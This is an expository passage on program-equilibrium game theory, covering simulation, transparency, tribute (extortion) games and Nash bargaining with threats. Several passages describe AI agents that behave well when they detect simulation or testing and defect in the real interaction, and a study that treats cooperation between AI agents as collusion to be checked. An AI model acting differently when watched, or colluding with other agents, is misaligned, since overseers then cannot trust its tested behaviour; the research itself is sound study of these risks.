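Cooper and colleagues also study the case where each program has only its own random numbers. The programs count rounds as before, but each from a separate list. They still finish, and they still punish anyone who deviates all the time. In the pirates' game, however, they can no longer sustain the even split of 10 pieces each.

Pirate 1 can beat them with a program that checks the number right after the one that ended its count, and defects if that number is below 3/4. A companion's program simulates him by removing numbers from the front of its own list, but it never removes this one. It therefore observes him either defecting in every earlier round, with probability 3/4, or cooperating in every one, so looking at more rounds adds no information. Worse, each companion uses a separate list, so their observations are independent of each other and of what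 pirate 1 actually does.

Suppose that a companion hires a lawyer after observing a defection. Both companions do so with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, and pirate 1 gets the following:

| | Both companions hire lawyers (9/16) | At most one does (7/16) |
|---|---|---|
| **Pirate 1 defects (3/4)** | 9 | 14 |
| **Pirate 1 cooperates (1/4)** | 9 | 10 |

His average is 10¾, more than the 10 he gets from the even split. If the companions respond by defecting instead, he still gets 14 whenever he defects, and his average is 10 21/32. Mixing the two responses doesn't help them either.

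The probability of 3/4 is a compromise. If pirate 1 always defected, both companions would notice and hire lawyers, and he would get 9. If he defected rarely, they could deter him by defecting in return, since he would usually be cooperating when they defected and would then get nothing. At 3/4, neither response deters him. Tennenholtz's programs avoid this problem because they compare texts, so they detect the changed program every time. Similarly, with a shared list, the companions would observe a defection exactly when pirate 1 was about to commit one.

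### When timing doesn't matter

Hiring lawyers works poorly as a punishment when programs randomise separately, because two pirates have to hire them at the same time. In some games, though, punishments add up whether or not they coincide. Cooper and colleagues call payoffs additively separable if each player's payoff is a sum of amounts, one for each player's action. They prove that in such games, programs without a shared list can sustain every outcome of independent choices that gives each player strictly more than her minimax value.

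The Prisoner's Dilemma used here, the waste game, and the game in which player 1 needs to know whom to punish all have this form. In the last of these, a player who defects with probability q gains 5q on average. Each of the other two programs detects this with probability at least (1 − ε)q, and each punishment lowers her payoff by 3, so she loses at least 6(1 − ε)q. Cooperation therefore holds if ε is less than 1/6. The tribute game isn't separable, because B loses more from an attack when he has kept his money. This is why partial and outright refusal gave different bounds on ε.

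Even two players can run into trouble when payoffs aren't separable. Cooper and colleagues change the trust game so that player 2 either keeps all $6 or returns $4. The target is for player 1 to send the money and for player 2 to return $4, which leaves player 2 with $2. Suppose player 2 is greedy with probability q, and player 1's program sends the money only if a simulated player 2 returns it. Player 2 then gets

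(1 − q)(2 + 4q),

which is 2.25 at q = 1/4. A little greed pays. Checking earlier rounds as well wouldn't prevent this, because player 2 could use pirate 1's trick to make all the simulated rounds agree.

Player 1 could check twice, using separate random numbers each time. This works if player 2's program returns the money without simulating anything, because player 1 can then run it repeatedly without risking an endless chain. If she sends the money only when both checks succeed, player 2's payoff becomes (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is never more than 2. In the tribute game, A could also check B's program several times, since the instruction PAY doesn't run anything.

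### Why no simulation-based program saves the pirates

In the trust game, a different simulation-based program can succeed where Cooper and colleagues' standard one fails. But they prove that no simulation-based program can enforce the pirates' even split without shared randomness. The result covers programs that use the others' code only by running it, and excludes those that punish a player by never finishing.

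A program's depth is the number of levels of simulation beneath it, which can vary at random. If a player changes her program's behaviour only when its depth is at least t, another program can observe the change only when its own depth is at least t + 1, because simulating her program uses one level.

Let t be the largest depth that pirate 1's program reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose he defects whenever it gets there. His companions can't deter him by defecting, because he still gets 14 at least three quarters of the time, for an average of at least 10.5. Lawyers can deter him only if pirate 2's program reaches depth t + 1 with probability at least 3/4. But pirate 2 could then defect whenever his program got that deep, and deterring him would require pirate 1's program to reach depth t + 2 with probability at least 3/4. This contradicts the definition of t as the largest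 such depth.

So simulation alone can't replace text comparison in general, although exactly which outcomes it can sustain remains an open question. Designers may be able to create a shared list themselves. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each designer writes a string of random digits into her program, as the two friends did, and that the programs combine the strings and generate the list from the result. But a finite string limits the number of rounds, and a program that knew it was in the last possible round could safely defect, since nobody could be simulating it. With long strings, working this out would hopefully take more effort than it was worth.

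### Watching a simulation together

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) have a single device run all the simulations. Before two AI agents act, the device shows them both a simulation of the situation they face. The simulated agents first watch a simulation of their own, and so on. At each level there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device shows no simulation and the agents at that level have to act immediately. Only the real agents' actions affect the payoffs.

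The simulations must be nested. If simulated agents had no simulation to watch, any agent who saw one would know that she was real and that nobody would respond to her action, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma she would defect. With nesting, an agent who has just watched a simulation may herself be in another, so her action may influence what the real agents do.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game. If the device runs another simulation with probability p, the chance that exactly k simulated decisions come before the real one is pᵏ(1 − p), which is the weight a patient player in a repeated game gives to round k + 1. A folk theorem follows, but it has drawbacks. One agent can refuse to cooperate unless her opponent cooperates even when she defects, which she does whenever the number of simulations is a multiple of ten. Some equilibria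 are also worse for the agents than the equilibria of the base game.

Kovarik and colleagues expect consent to limit the damage. A player has to delegate her decision to an agent that the device can simulate, and she is unlikely to if she expects to lose by it. In the tribute game, B gets 4 without the device, so he wouldn't join an arrangement that left him with 2. The need for consent protects him only if refusing doesn't leave him worse off. It also doesn't prevent an unfair split of the gains. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who gets 0 by default might accept 0.5 while the other gets 2.5.

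An agent can also threaten to harm simulations. In 2004, the philosopher Adam Elga wrote about getting a villain, Dr. Evil, to cooperate by threatening to torture simulated copies of him. Dr. Evil has reason to comply if he can't rule out being a copy. Kovarik and colleagues point out that such a threat doesn't work on an agent that cares only about the real world, even if the agent is itself a simulation. They think designers would naturally build agents of that kind. A's threat to B still works on these agents because the attack takes place in the real world.

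All of this requires that agents cannot tell simulation from reality. If B's program could tell the difference, it would pay in simulations and keep the money in the real game. Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge that a capable agent might be able to find out, for example by running an experiment whose result the simulation gets wrong.

### When only one player can simulate

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023), an earlier paper by the same group, studies games in which one player can pay to learn the other's action before choosing her own. In the main example, Alice decides whether to let an AI from the company Bobble manage her $100,000. If she does and the AI is honest, she and Bobble make $25,000 each. If it cheats, Bobble takes $150,000, including all her savings. Without simulation, Alice expects to be cheated and declines.

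Suppose Alice can simulate the AI for $7,000. In the better of the two kinds of equilibrium, Bobble cheats 7% of the time, and Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6. Bobble gets $25,000 on average whether it cheats or not, since a cheating AI earns $150,000 one time in six. Alice averages $16,250 whether she simulates or not. If simulation became cheaper, Bobble would cheat less, but Alice wouldn't simulate more often, because her rate of checking depends on how much Bobble could gain by cheating. Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap simulation can benefit both players in any game where lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle.

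This simulator does not make threats like A's. Kovařík and colleagues assume that she always picks her best reply to what she has learned, so she could not extort B, just as A could not if she chose her action after seeing whether B had paid.

Simulation can still do harm in this model, partly because it gives power to the player on the receiving end. Take their commitment game, where the simulator's payoff comes first:

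| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **D** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player does better with L whatever the simulator plays, so the simulator plays D and gets 2. If the simulator can observe the choice for free, there is a second equilibrium in which the column player picks R and the simulator's best reply is U, which gives the simulator 1 and the column player 2. The column player can use R to force this concession only because the simulator will see it. If someone paid the simulator to look, the original equilibrium would disappear. Similarly, in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face, subsidised simulation eliminates the equilibrium that the simulator prefers, because a driver who knows that the other will look first can go straight.

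In another of their examples, simulation leaves both players worse off. Two people can start a business that pays each of them 100, after which the second protects her share with a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess sends the first partner to jail, so he doesn't try to steal her money. But if he can cheaply simulate her choice, he will know the password. She foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100, even though he never threatened her.

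### Mixing proof and simulation

Designers who haven't communicated may choose different methods, with one using proof and the other simulation. Oesterheld (2022) shows that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs built on these methods mostly cooperate with each other. The exception is CliqueBot, which defects against all the others. They defect against it too, except that ε-grounded FairBot occasionally cooperates regardless of its opponent.

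Suppose ε-grounded FairBot plays against a proof-based FairBot, and let P be the statement that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates. If P is provable, the proof-based program finds the proof and cooperates. ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates too, because it either cooperates outright or copies its opponent, which cooperates. So "if P is provable, then P is true" is itself provable. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate. Oesterheld mostly sets aside limits on the length of proofs.

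PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program would defect against DefectBot, but ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore weakens the requirement, so that the other program must provably defect against DefectBot with at least some probability θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects, and ε-grounded FairBot cooperates only with probability ε. Programs that cooperate if they can prove "if I cooperate, the other program does too" also achieve mutual cooperation with ε-grounded FairBot, because its copying makes that statement true. If ε is at most 2/3 and θ is at most 1 − ε, any two of these four programs form an equilibrium in which both cooperate.

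Oesterheld calls these results reassuring, which they are for cooperation, but the argument from Löb's theorem applies equally to tribute. Suppose A's program simulates B's, and B's program pays only if it can prove that A's will stay peaceful. If there is such a proof, B's program pays, and A's program stays peaceful whether or not it simulates. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists, so B's program pays even though the two designers never agreed on a method.

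## How much must one program see of another for a threat to work?

In the games discussed so far, each program could read or run all of the other's source code. In practice, an agent may know much less about another, perhaps only how it behaved in some tests or which company built it. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about the other program instead of the other's source code.

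### A belief in place of the text

The belief is a list of probabilities, one for each program that the other designer might have submitted. For example, A's program might receive "80% a program that pays, 20% a program that keeps the money". A "transparency map" determines which belief A's program receives for each program that B could submit. A second map does the same for B's program.

At one extreme, the belief assigns probability 1 to the program the other designer submitted, and CliqueBot and similar programs work as before. At the other extreme, every program produces the same belief, so the input contains no information about the other program, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the base game.

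Between these extremes, it matters whether the belief reveals anything about behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if she can always change what her program does without changing the belief that the other program receives. More exactly, for any program she might submit, any belief it might receive and any action, there must be another program that takes that action when it receives that belief, and that gives the other player's program the same belief as the original did.

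They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, pure (non-randomised) program equilibria produce exactly the same outcomes as the base game's pure equilibria. Suppose two programs form a pure equilibrium and play actions a and b. Let x be player 1's best reply to b in the base game. Player 1 could submit a program that looks the same to player 2's program but plays x. Player 2's program would receive the same belief as before and still play b. Since player 1 can't gain by switching programs, a must already earn her as much as x against b, so a is also a best reply to b. The same argument applies to player 2, so a and b form an equilibrium of the base game. Conversely, players can sustain any pure equilibrium of the base game by submitting programs that ignore their input.

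A program can therefore reveal a great deal without letting anyone threaten its designer effectively. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) describes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each designer attaches a tag, a number from 1 to 100, to her program, and each program can respond to the other's tag. Both programs defect in every equilibrium, because a designer can attach any tag to a program that defects.

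Tests have a similar weakness. If A's program can see only how B's program behaved in a set of tests, B can submit a program that pays in every test and keeps the money otherwise. Duclaux and colleagues note that testing deters this only if B's program can't distinguish the tests from the real interaction.

### A program that only looks like a payer

In the tribute game, A gets 4 and B gets 2 if B pays and A stays peaceful. Suppose A's program can see only the first line of B's, and stays peaceful if that line is PAY. B can write PAY on the first line and cancel the payment on the second. A's program can't distinguish B from an honest payer, so it stays peaceful and B gets 4. Making A's program attack even when the first line is PAY doesn't help, because it would then attack honest payers too and B would have no reason to pay. That leaves only the base game's outcome, in which A gets 2 and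 B gets 4.

A doesn't need to see everything, though. As a simple extension of the example, suppose that her program recognises a program that keeps the money with probability d, mistakes a payer for a keeper with probability f, and attacks whenever it thinks it has found a keeper. B gets 4 − 8d on average by keeping his money and 2 − 7f by paying, so he pays if

d ≥ 1/4 + 7f/8.

If A's program never attacks a payer, catching one keeper in four is enough. If it wrongly attacks one payer in ten, it has to catch just over a third of the keepers. If it can't tell keepers from payers, d equals f, and the condition can't be met.

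False alarms, like mistakes in B's program, mean that keeping the threat lowers A's payoff, in this case by 3f on average. She therefore keeps it only if B's program checks for it before paying, so B's program must also see some of A's program.

### When only one side is readable

Duclaux and colleagues also prove a one-sided version of their theorem. If only one player has undetectable deviations, then in any program equilibrium without randomising, her action must be a best reply to the other player's, but the other player's need not be a best reply to hers. The table applies this result to the two games. "First player" means A in the tribute game and Row in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

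| Whose program can read the other's? | Tribute game | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both | B may have to pay | both may cooperate |
| Only the first player's | B may have to pay | both defect |
| Only the second player's | B keeps his money in peace | both defect |
| Neither | B keeps his money in peace | both defect |

B does better if A's program can't read his. A can collect tribute even if B's program can't read hers, because staying peaceful is already her best reply to payment. But then B's program can't make payment depend on the threat, so even a small chance of mistakes gives A a reason to drop the threat. A's commitment survives mistakes only if B's program can see the threat.

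In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who makes her program unreadable escapes punishment for defecting, but she also has no way to promise cooperation, so both players get 0 instead of 2.

No general rule determines which side gains when only one is readable. In the tribute game the reader gains, provided she can commit to a punishment. If the reader instead always picks her best reply, as Kovařík and colleagues assume, the readable player can sometimes gain by committing first. Knowing less can also be an advantage. In an example by Oesterheld and colleagues, both programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate with copies of themselves, but one fails to recognise a copy with probability ε and defects. With the payoffs used here, its designer gets 2 + ε on average and the other gets 2 − 3ε. If ε is small, the other designer has to accept this, since any different program would get her at most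 0.

### An experiment with eight programs

The theorem covers programs that reveal nothing relevant. Duclaux and colleagues ran numerical experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used here, to study what happens as programs reveal more. Designers choose from a library of eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, the proof-based DupocBot and CupodBot, and four programs that use simulation.

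| Program | When does it cooperate? |
|---|---|
| **TitForTatBot** | if the other program cooperates with CooperateBot |
| **DBot** | if the other program defects against DefectBot |
| **OBot** | if the other program cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| **EBot** | if the other program defects against DefectBot, and cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its move |

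They first gave the programs full transparency and computed every equilibrium, including those in which designers pick their programs at random. The sets of equilibria have 21 corners, called extreme equilibria, which fall into three groups. Within each group, either designer can use any of the listed strategies or a blend of them.

| Group | Strategies | Extreme equilibria | Chance that both cooperate | Payoff to each |
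|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full cooperation** | DupocBot; or CooperateBot 2/3, DupocBot 1/3; or TitForTatBot 2/3, DupocBot 1/3; or CooperateBot 2/3, TitForTatBot 2/9, DupocBot 1/9 | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| **Partial cooperation** | CooperateBot 1/2, OBot 1/3, EBot 1/6 | 1 | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| **No cooperation** | DefectBot; or DefectBot 2/3, OBot 1/3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

DupocBot has a probability of at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and it is the only program that appears in all of them. Little punishment is needed. Against an opponent that plays CooperateBot two thirds of the time and DupocBot one third of the time, DefectBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and 0 from DupocBot, which averages 2, the same as cooperating.

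They used replicator dynamics, a standard model from evolutionary game theory, to see which equilibria a population might reach. Programs meet at random, and a program's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its average payoff minus the population's average. They started from 1,000 randomly chosen mixtures of the eight programs, and all ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, CooperateBot, DupocBot and TitForTatBot survived together. DupocBot survived in every run, with a final share between 15% and 100%.

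Changing the library made a modest difference. Removing CupodBot changed none of these conclusions. Adding CupodTrollBot and a counterpart that defects only against DupocBot lowered the share of populations that reached full cooperation to 97.5%. Because the counterpart cooperates with DefectBot but not with DupocBot, DupocBot spreads very slowly once it is rare. When two more proof-based programs were also added, the share returned to 100%. The outcomes of two pairings in the original library depend on how long certain proofs are, which is an open question. Under the opposite assumption about these pairings, 959 populations reached full cooperation and 41 were still at mutual defection when the simulation ended.

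### Less than full transparency

In the next experiment, Duclaux and colleagues made the programs uncertain about each other. Each program receives a belief about which of eight candidate programs the other designer chose, with the most weight on the real choice and less on programs further from it. The program works out how it would act against each candidate, then cooperates if the candidates it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, a threshold the researchers call the program's caution.

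They measured the distance between programs in two ways. The behavioural distance is the number of opponents, out of the eight, against which two programs act differently. The syntactic distance is the number of edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, divided by the length of the longer program. To compare the two, they defined the transparency level as the share of the uncertainty about the other program's identity that the signal removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits of information, so a level of 0.5 corresponds to 1.5 bits.

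At each level of caution from 0.5 to 1, they found a sharp threshold for full cooperation:

| Caution α | Threshold, behavioural | Threshold, syntactic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At or above the threshold, full cooperation is an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it, although mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Below the threshold, populations almost always ended in mutual defection. For example, with behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, and every population cooperates fully at 0.48. With the same signals and caution, the partially cooperative equilibrium appears at a higher transparency, 0.71.

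The exceptions are three narrow ranges of low transparency, all with behavioural signals: at 0.03 for a caution of 0.7, from 0.13 to 0.15 for 0.8, and from 0.34 to 0.37 for 0.9. Two other equilibria exist there, in which both players cooperate one sixth or one third of the time. The populations cycle indefinitely among CupodBot, DupocBot, EBot and TitForTatBot, and both players cooperate in about a fifth of the encounters. The single threshold depends on the assumption about unsolved proof lengths. Under the opposite assumption, cautious programs can also cooperate fully in some separate ranges of low transparency.

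Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation as something to prevent because it represents collusion in their model. Someone designing checks between AI agents would therefore want to stay below the thresholds, and the paper suggests controlling how much the agents can learn about each other.

The numbers won't carry over to real agents, partly because of how these programs use their beliefs. At any transparency above zero, each of the eight programs produces a different belief, so a program that knew the transparency map could work out exactly which opponent it faced. The programs in the experiment instead use the probabilities as given and compare a total with α. At a caution of 1, for example, every program except CooperateBot defects until transparency is complete, because the belief always leaves some probability on a candidate that the program would defect against.

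The library is also small and hand-picked, and an equilibrium only has to withstand switches to the other seven programs. The library contains no program written to imitate DupocBot and then defect. A copy of DupocBot with one action altered would have almost the same syntactic signal, and the theorem about undetectable deviations suggests that such imitators are the main danger to cooperation. The experiments included no game like tribute or waste, so they don't show whether transparency helps extortion as much as it helps cooperation.

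### Seeing only a number

Oesterheld and colleagues let each program see only a single number that measures how different the two programs are. In their main example, a Prisoner's Dilemma equivalent to the one used here, each designer chooses a threshold, and her program cooperates if the number it sees is at or below that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program.

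If both designers choose a threshold of 1, both programs always cooperate. If Row lowers hers to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1, so her program cooperates with probability 0.8 and Column's with probability 0.9. Row's average payoff falls from 2 to 3 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.9. A small deviation therefore brings a small punishment, whereas CliqueBot would defect even if the other program's source differed from its own by a single space.

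Any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium. At 0.4, both programs cooperate 40% of the time, and neither designer can raise that figure alone. Larger noise doesn't prevent cooperation, because the designers can raise their thresholds to match. But if the noise has no upper limit, full cooperation is no longer an equilibrium.

For any individually rational outcome, there is provably some measure of difference that sustains it, and the measure needs only two values, 0 and 1. It is 0 if both designers submit the required programs and 1 otherwise, and the programs punish when it is 1. One bit is therefore enough to enforce the full tribute, but whoever defines the measure has to build the required programs into its definition.

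More natural measures can enforce fewer outcomes. Suppose the game is symmetric and has additively separable payoffs, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the waste game. Suppose also that the measure treats the players alike, gives its lowest readings to copies, and reveals nothing specific when the reading is high. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that both players then get the same payoff in any equilibrium that isn't Pareto-dominated by another equilibrium. Bad equilibria, such as waste, can still exist.

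The last condition on the measure matters for threats, as one of their examples shows. The names of the actions are added here.

| Action | Worth to oneself | Worth to the other player |
|---|---|---|
| **Refrain** | 0 | 0 |
| **Take** | 1 | −2 |
| **Wreck** | −1 | −5 |

In the base game both players choose Take and get −1 each. Now suppose the measure reveals whether the two programs have any action in common. Player 1's program chooses Take if they have none and Wreck if they do. Player 2 would get −4 if her program chose Take, so she submits one that always refrains and gets −2. Player 1 gets 1, the highest payoff in the game. Here a high reading does reveal that player 2's program refrains.

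A single number is also easier for a neural network to use than another network's billions of parameters. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. They first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, then alternately trained the two to respond better to each other. In 26 of 28 runs the networks kept cooperating partially, and the average payoff was about −2.77. Without the first stage, they generally ended up defecting.

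Similarity can also support cooperation without punishment. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), an agent considering a change of strategy treats its own choice as evidence about similar agents, and expects another agent to make the same change with probability b. At b = 0, the equilibrium concept reduces to ordinary Nash equilibrium. In some of the paper's games, full cooperation is the only equilibrium once b exceeds 1/2 or 2/3. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting expects a payoff of 3(1 − b), so she prefers to keep cooperating when b is more than 1/3.

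## Which of the many equilibria gets played?

In the tribute game, programs can sustain full tribute, no tribute and everything between. If B pays with probability p, A gets 2 + 2p and B gets 4 − 2p, so A wants p to be 1 and B wants it to be 0. The folk theorem covers all these outcomes and gives no reason to expect one over another. But the designers have to expect the same outcome, because a program written for full tribute will punish a program written for no tribute.

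Game theorists call this equilibrium selection. They have proposed several grounds for choosing an equilibrium, most of which work better in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the tribute game.

### Efficiency and symmetry

Requiring the outcome to be Pareto-optimal would settle the waste game, where each player gets 3 if both choose Normal, and neither can get more than 3 in any outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it would rule out mutual defection but leave unequal outcomes, such as 0.5 for one player and 2.5 for the other. Requiring symmetry as well would rule these out, because the two players are in the same position and a theory that treats them alike has to give them equal payoffs. The best equal payoffs are 2 each. The differently built programs that Oesterheld studied can cooperate partly because they all aim at this outcome.

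In the tribute game, every level of tribute is Pareto-optimal. The payoffs always add up to 6, so choosing the highest total doesn't help either. Symmetry doesn't apply, since only A can attack and only B can pay.

Choosing the equilibrium with equal payoffs can lead to any level of tribute, depending on the units used for each player's payoffs. Payoffs in game theory describe only each player's own preferences, including preferences between gambles, and there is no common unit for comparing one player's with another's. The original payoffs are equal at half the tribute, when each player gets 3. Doubling all of A's payoffs describes the same preferences, but A then gets 4 + 4p and B gets 4 − 2p, which are equal when B pays nothing. If we double B's payoffs instead, the two players' payoffs are equal at full tribute.

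### What stands out

People often coordinate without any such principle, by picking the option that stands out. Schelling called such options focal points. In one of the informal experiments he describes in *The Strategy of Conflict*, two people had to name heads or tails without communicating. If both said heads, the first got $3 and the second $2. If both said tails, the first got $2 and the second $3. If they disagreed, neither got anything. Heads was the choice of 16 of the 22 people in the first role and 15 of the 22 in the second. So most people in the second role chose the side that paid them less, presumably because they expected their partner to say heads.

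So a focal point can favour one side and still work. But in the tribute game, several outcomes stand out. No tribute is what the players would choose without programs, half the tribute looks like a fair compromise, and full tribute needs only the instruction PAY. Each designer may find the outcome that suits her own side the most obvious.

Designers in a one-off program game also have little information about which equilibrium the others will choose. Schelling's essay on bargaining deals partly with tacit bargaining, in which opponents watch and interpret each other's behaviour. Designers who submit their programs simultaneously have no behaviour to watch, although they might share some expectations from having read the same textbooks.

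The players could agree on a rule for choosing an outcome. Each program would have a list of outcomes that it accepts, and the shared rule would pick one that is on both lists. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* shows, for programs of roughly this kind, that nobody has a reason to reject the rule that another player proposes, because the players can reach the same outcomes under any rule by changing what their programs accept. But the players would then disagree over what to put on the lists. A would like hers to contain only full tribute, and B would like his to contain only peace without payment.

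### Splitting the gains from agreement

Bargaining theory addresses this conflict directly. The mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), considered two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences. If they fail to agree, they get the payoffs at the disagreement point, which we can write as d_A for A and d_B for B. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises the product of their gains,

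(a − d_A)(b − d_B),

where a and b are the payoffs from the agreement.

He derived this formula from four conditions. The agreement should be Pareto-optimal, it should treat players in identical positions alike, it should not depend on the units of either player's payoffs, and it should stay the same if agreements the players would not have chosen become unavailable. The third condition avoids the problem with equal payoffs, because doubling one player's payoffs doubles every product, so the same agreement still has the largest product.

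Since a + b = 6 in the tribute game, the formula gives both players the same gain over the disagreement point, or comes as close to this as the limits on tribute allow. The result depends on where that point is:

| If they fail to agree, they get | A's and B's payoffs | Nash's solution |
|---|---|---|
| the base game's equilibrium | 2, 4 | no tribute (2, 4) |
| their minimax values | 2, −4 | full tribute (4, 2) |
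| an attack and no payment | 0, −4 | full tribute (4, 2) |

This resembles the difficulty of choosing a baseline for extortion, where B owes nothing if the outcome without an agreement is peace and everything if it is war.

### Bargaining with threats

In his first theory, Nash took the disagreement point as given. Three years later, Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, let the players determine it by making threats. The negotiation has four steps:

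1. Each player chooses a threat, which is a strategy for the base game, possibly a randomised one. She has to carry it out if they fail to agree.
2. The players tell each other their threats.
3. Each player independently demands a payoff.
4. If some agreement satisfies both demands, the players get what they demanded. Otherwise they carry out their threats.

The third step, like the tribute game itself, has many equilibria. Suppose the threats are to attack and to keep the money. If A demands 3.4 and B demands 2.6, neither can gain by changing only her own demand. The same is true of 2.5 and 3.5, or any other pair that adds up to 6 within the possible range of tribute.

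To choose among these pairs, Nash supposed that the players are slightly unsure which demands are compatible, so that demands adding up to a bit more than 6 might still succeed. If A asks for slightly more, she gets more when the demands are compatible, but she also makes failure more likely, and failure would cost her a − d_A. For B, failure would cost b − d_B. A slight increase in either demand raises the risk equally, so the player with less to lose can better afford to push. The demands are in balance when

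a − d_A = b − d_B.

As the uncertainty approaches zero, the demands approach the pair that maximises the product of the gains, so Nash's solution is the only one of the many equilibria that remains.

Not everyone finds this argument sufficient. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) develop a suggestion that Nash made but did not pursue for choosing among the equilibria. They consider it an arguably more solid foundation for the same solution. Nash also derived the solution from axioms. An earlier RAND paper with the same title, *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1950), already describes both approaches.

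Players who foresee the bargain can work out which threats to make. With a + b = 6, the balance condition gives

a = 3 + (d_A − d_B)/2,

limited to the range from 2 to 4. A therefore wants a threat that makes d_A − d_B as large as possible, and B wants one that makes it as small as possible. Their interests in choosing threats are completely opposed, even though both want to avoid carrying them out.

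| Threats | Disagreement point | d_A − d_B | Resulting bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stays peaceful, B keeps his money | 2, 4 | −2 | 2, 4 |
| A stays peaceful, B pays | 4, 2 | 2 | 4, 2 |
| A attacks, B keeps his money | 0, −4 | 4 | 4, 2 |
| A attacks, B pays | 1, −5 | 6 | 4, 2 |

Attacking is A's best threat whatever B threatens. Keeping the money is B's best, although it no longer helps him once A threatens to attack. The disagreement point is then (0, −4), and Nash's solution maximises a(b + 4). Since b is 6 − a, this equals

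a(10 − a),

which is 16 without tribute, 21 at half the tribute and 24 at full tribute. It would peak at a = 5, but A can get at most 4, so B pays the full tribute and they get 4 and 2.

If the talks failed at half the tribute, A would lose 3 and B would lose 7, so B would give way. At full tribute, A would lose 4 and B would still lose more, 6, but B can't pay any more. If he could pay one and a half times the full tribute at the same rate, the bargain would leave A with 5 and B with 1.

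### Why it pays to do harm cheaply

Suppose that an attack costs A an amount c and B an amount h, compared with peace without payment. The disagreement point is (2 − c, 4 − h), and as long as the harm exceeds the cost, A gets

a = 2 + (h − c)/2,

up to the maximum of 4. She collects half the difference between the harm she can do and what it costs her. In the tribute game the harm is 8 and the cost is 2, so half the difference is 3, which is more than the full tribute of 2. If the attack cost her 6, she would collect only half the tribute. If it cost her 8, she would get nothing from the threat.

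How much A would lose by attacking doesn't affect whether full tribute is a program equilibrium. In Nash's theory, A doesn't expect to attack either, but she would suffer that loss if the talks failed, so it limits how much tribute she can demand.

This also affects how strong the threat needs to be. If A threatens to attack with probability r, Nash's solution gives her 2 + 3r, so she gets the full tribute only if r is at least two thirds. If r is one quarter, she gets 2.75. A program equilibrium can sustain full tribute even when r is one quarter, but only if the players already expect that outcome.

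B can gain by making himself harder to hurt, but only if he reduces the harm below 6. Reducing it from 8 to 6 changes nothing, because A still gets the full tribute. Each further unit of reduction saves B half a unit.

In Nash's theory, the best threat can be milder than the harshest one available. Suppose A had a third action that left her with −10 and B with −6, whatever B did. Tennenholtz's construction would punish B with this action, because it holds B to the lowest payoff. In Nash's theory, A would still threaten the ordinary attack, because the harsher action would hurt her far more than it would hurt B. In the original tribute game, the two theories use the same punishments. So if both designers submit Tennenholtz's program but with different target outcomes, A's program attacks, B's keeps his money, and they end up at Nash's disagreement point.

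### What a critic of Nash could deny

**Binding threats.** A would rather not attack once the talks have failed, so Nash has to assume that something forces her to. He imagines an umpire who enforces threats and agreements. *Commitments to threat strategies in Nash bargaining* (1993) objects that committing to a threat is voluntary in principle, and lets players choose whether to commit. This doesn't help B, because A would choose to. Abreu and Pearce find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated games with contracts. A program game needs no umpire, because programs are assumed to run as written.

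When B chooses his threat, he can only pick what he does if the talks fail. He can't commit to a way of bargaining, such as refusing every agreement that involves payment. In a program game he can, by submitting a program that always keeps his money. If A expects that program, her best reply is a program that stays peaceful, and B gets 4. If both players commit to their preferred outcomes at the same time, A's program attacks B's.

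One of Nash's axioms makes this possibility easy to miss. It says that a player can't gain from having fewer threats to choose from, but Nash applies it with the set of possible agreements held fixed. B would gain if he could remove payment from that set, since A would then have nothing to win by threatening him.

**Knowledge and skill.** A has to know how much an attack would hurt B. If she believed it would lower his payoff by 4 instead of 8, she would expect them to agree on half the tribute. B therefore has a reason to seem less vulnerable than he is. In a program game, the programs can read each other's code, but that code need not contain their designers' preferences.

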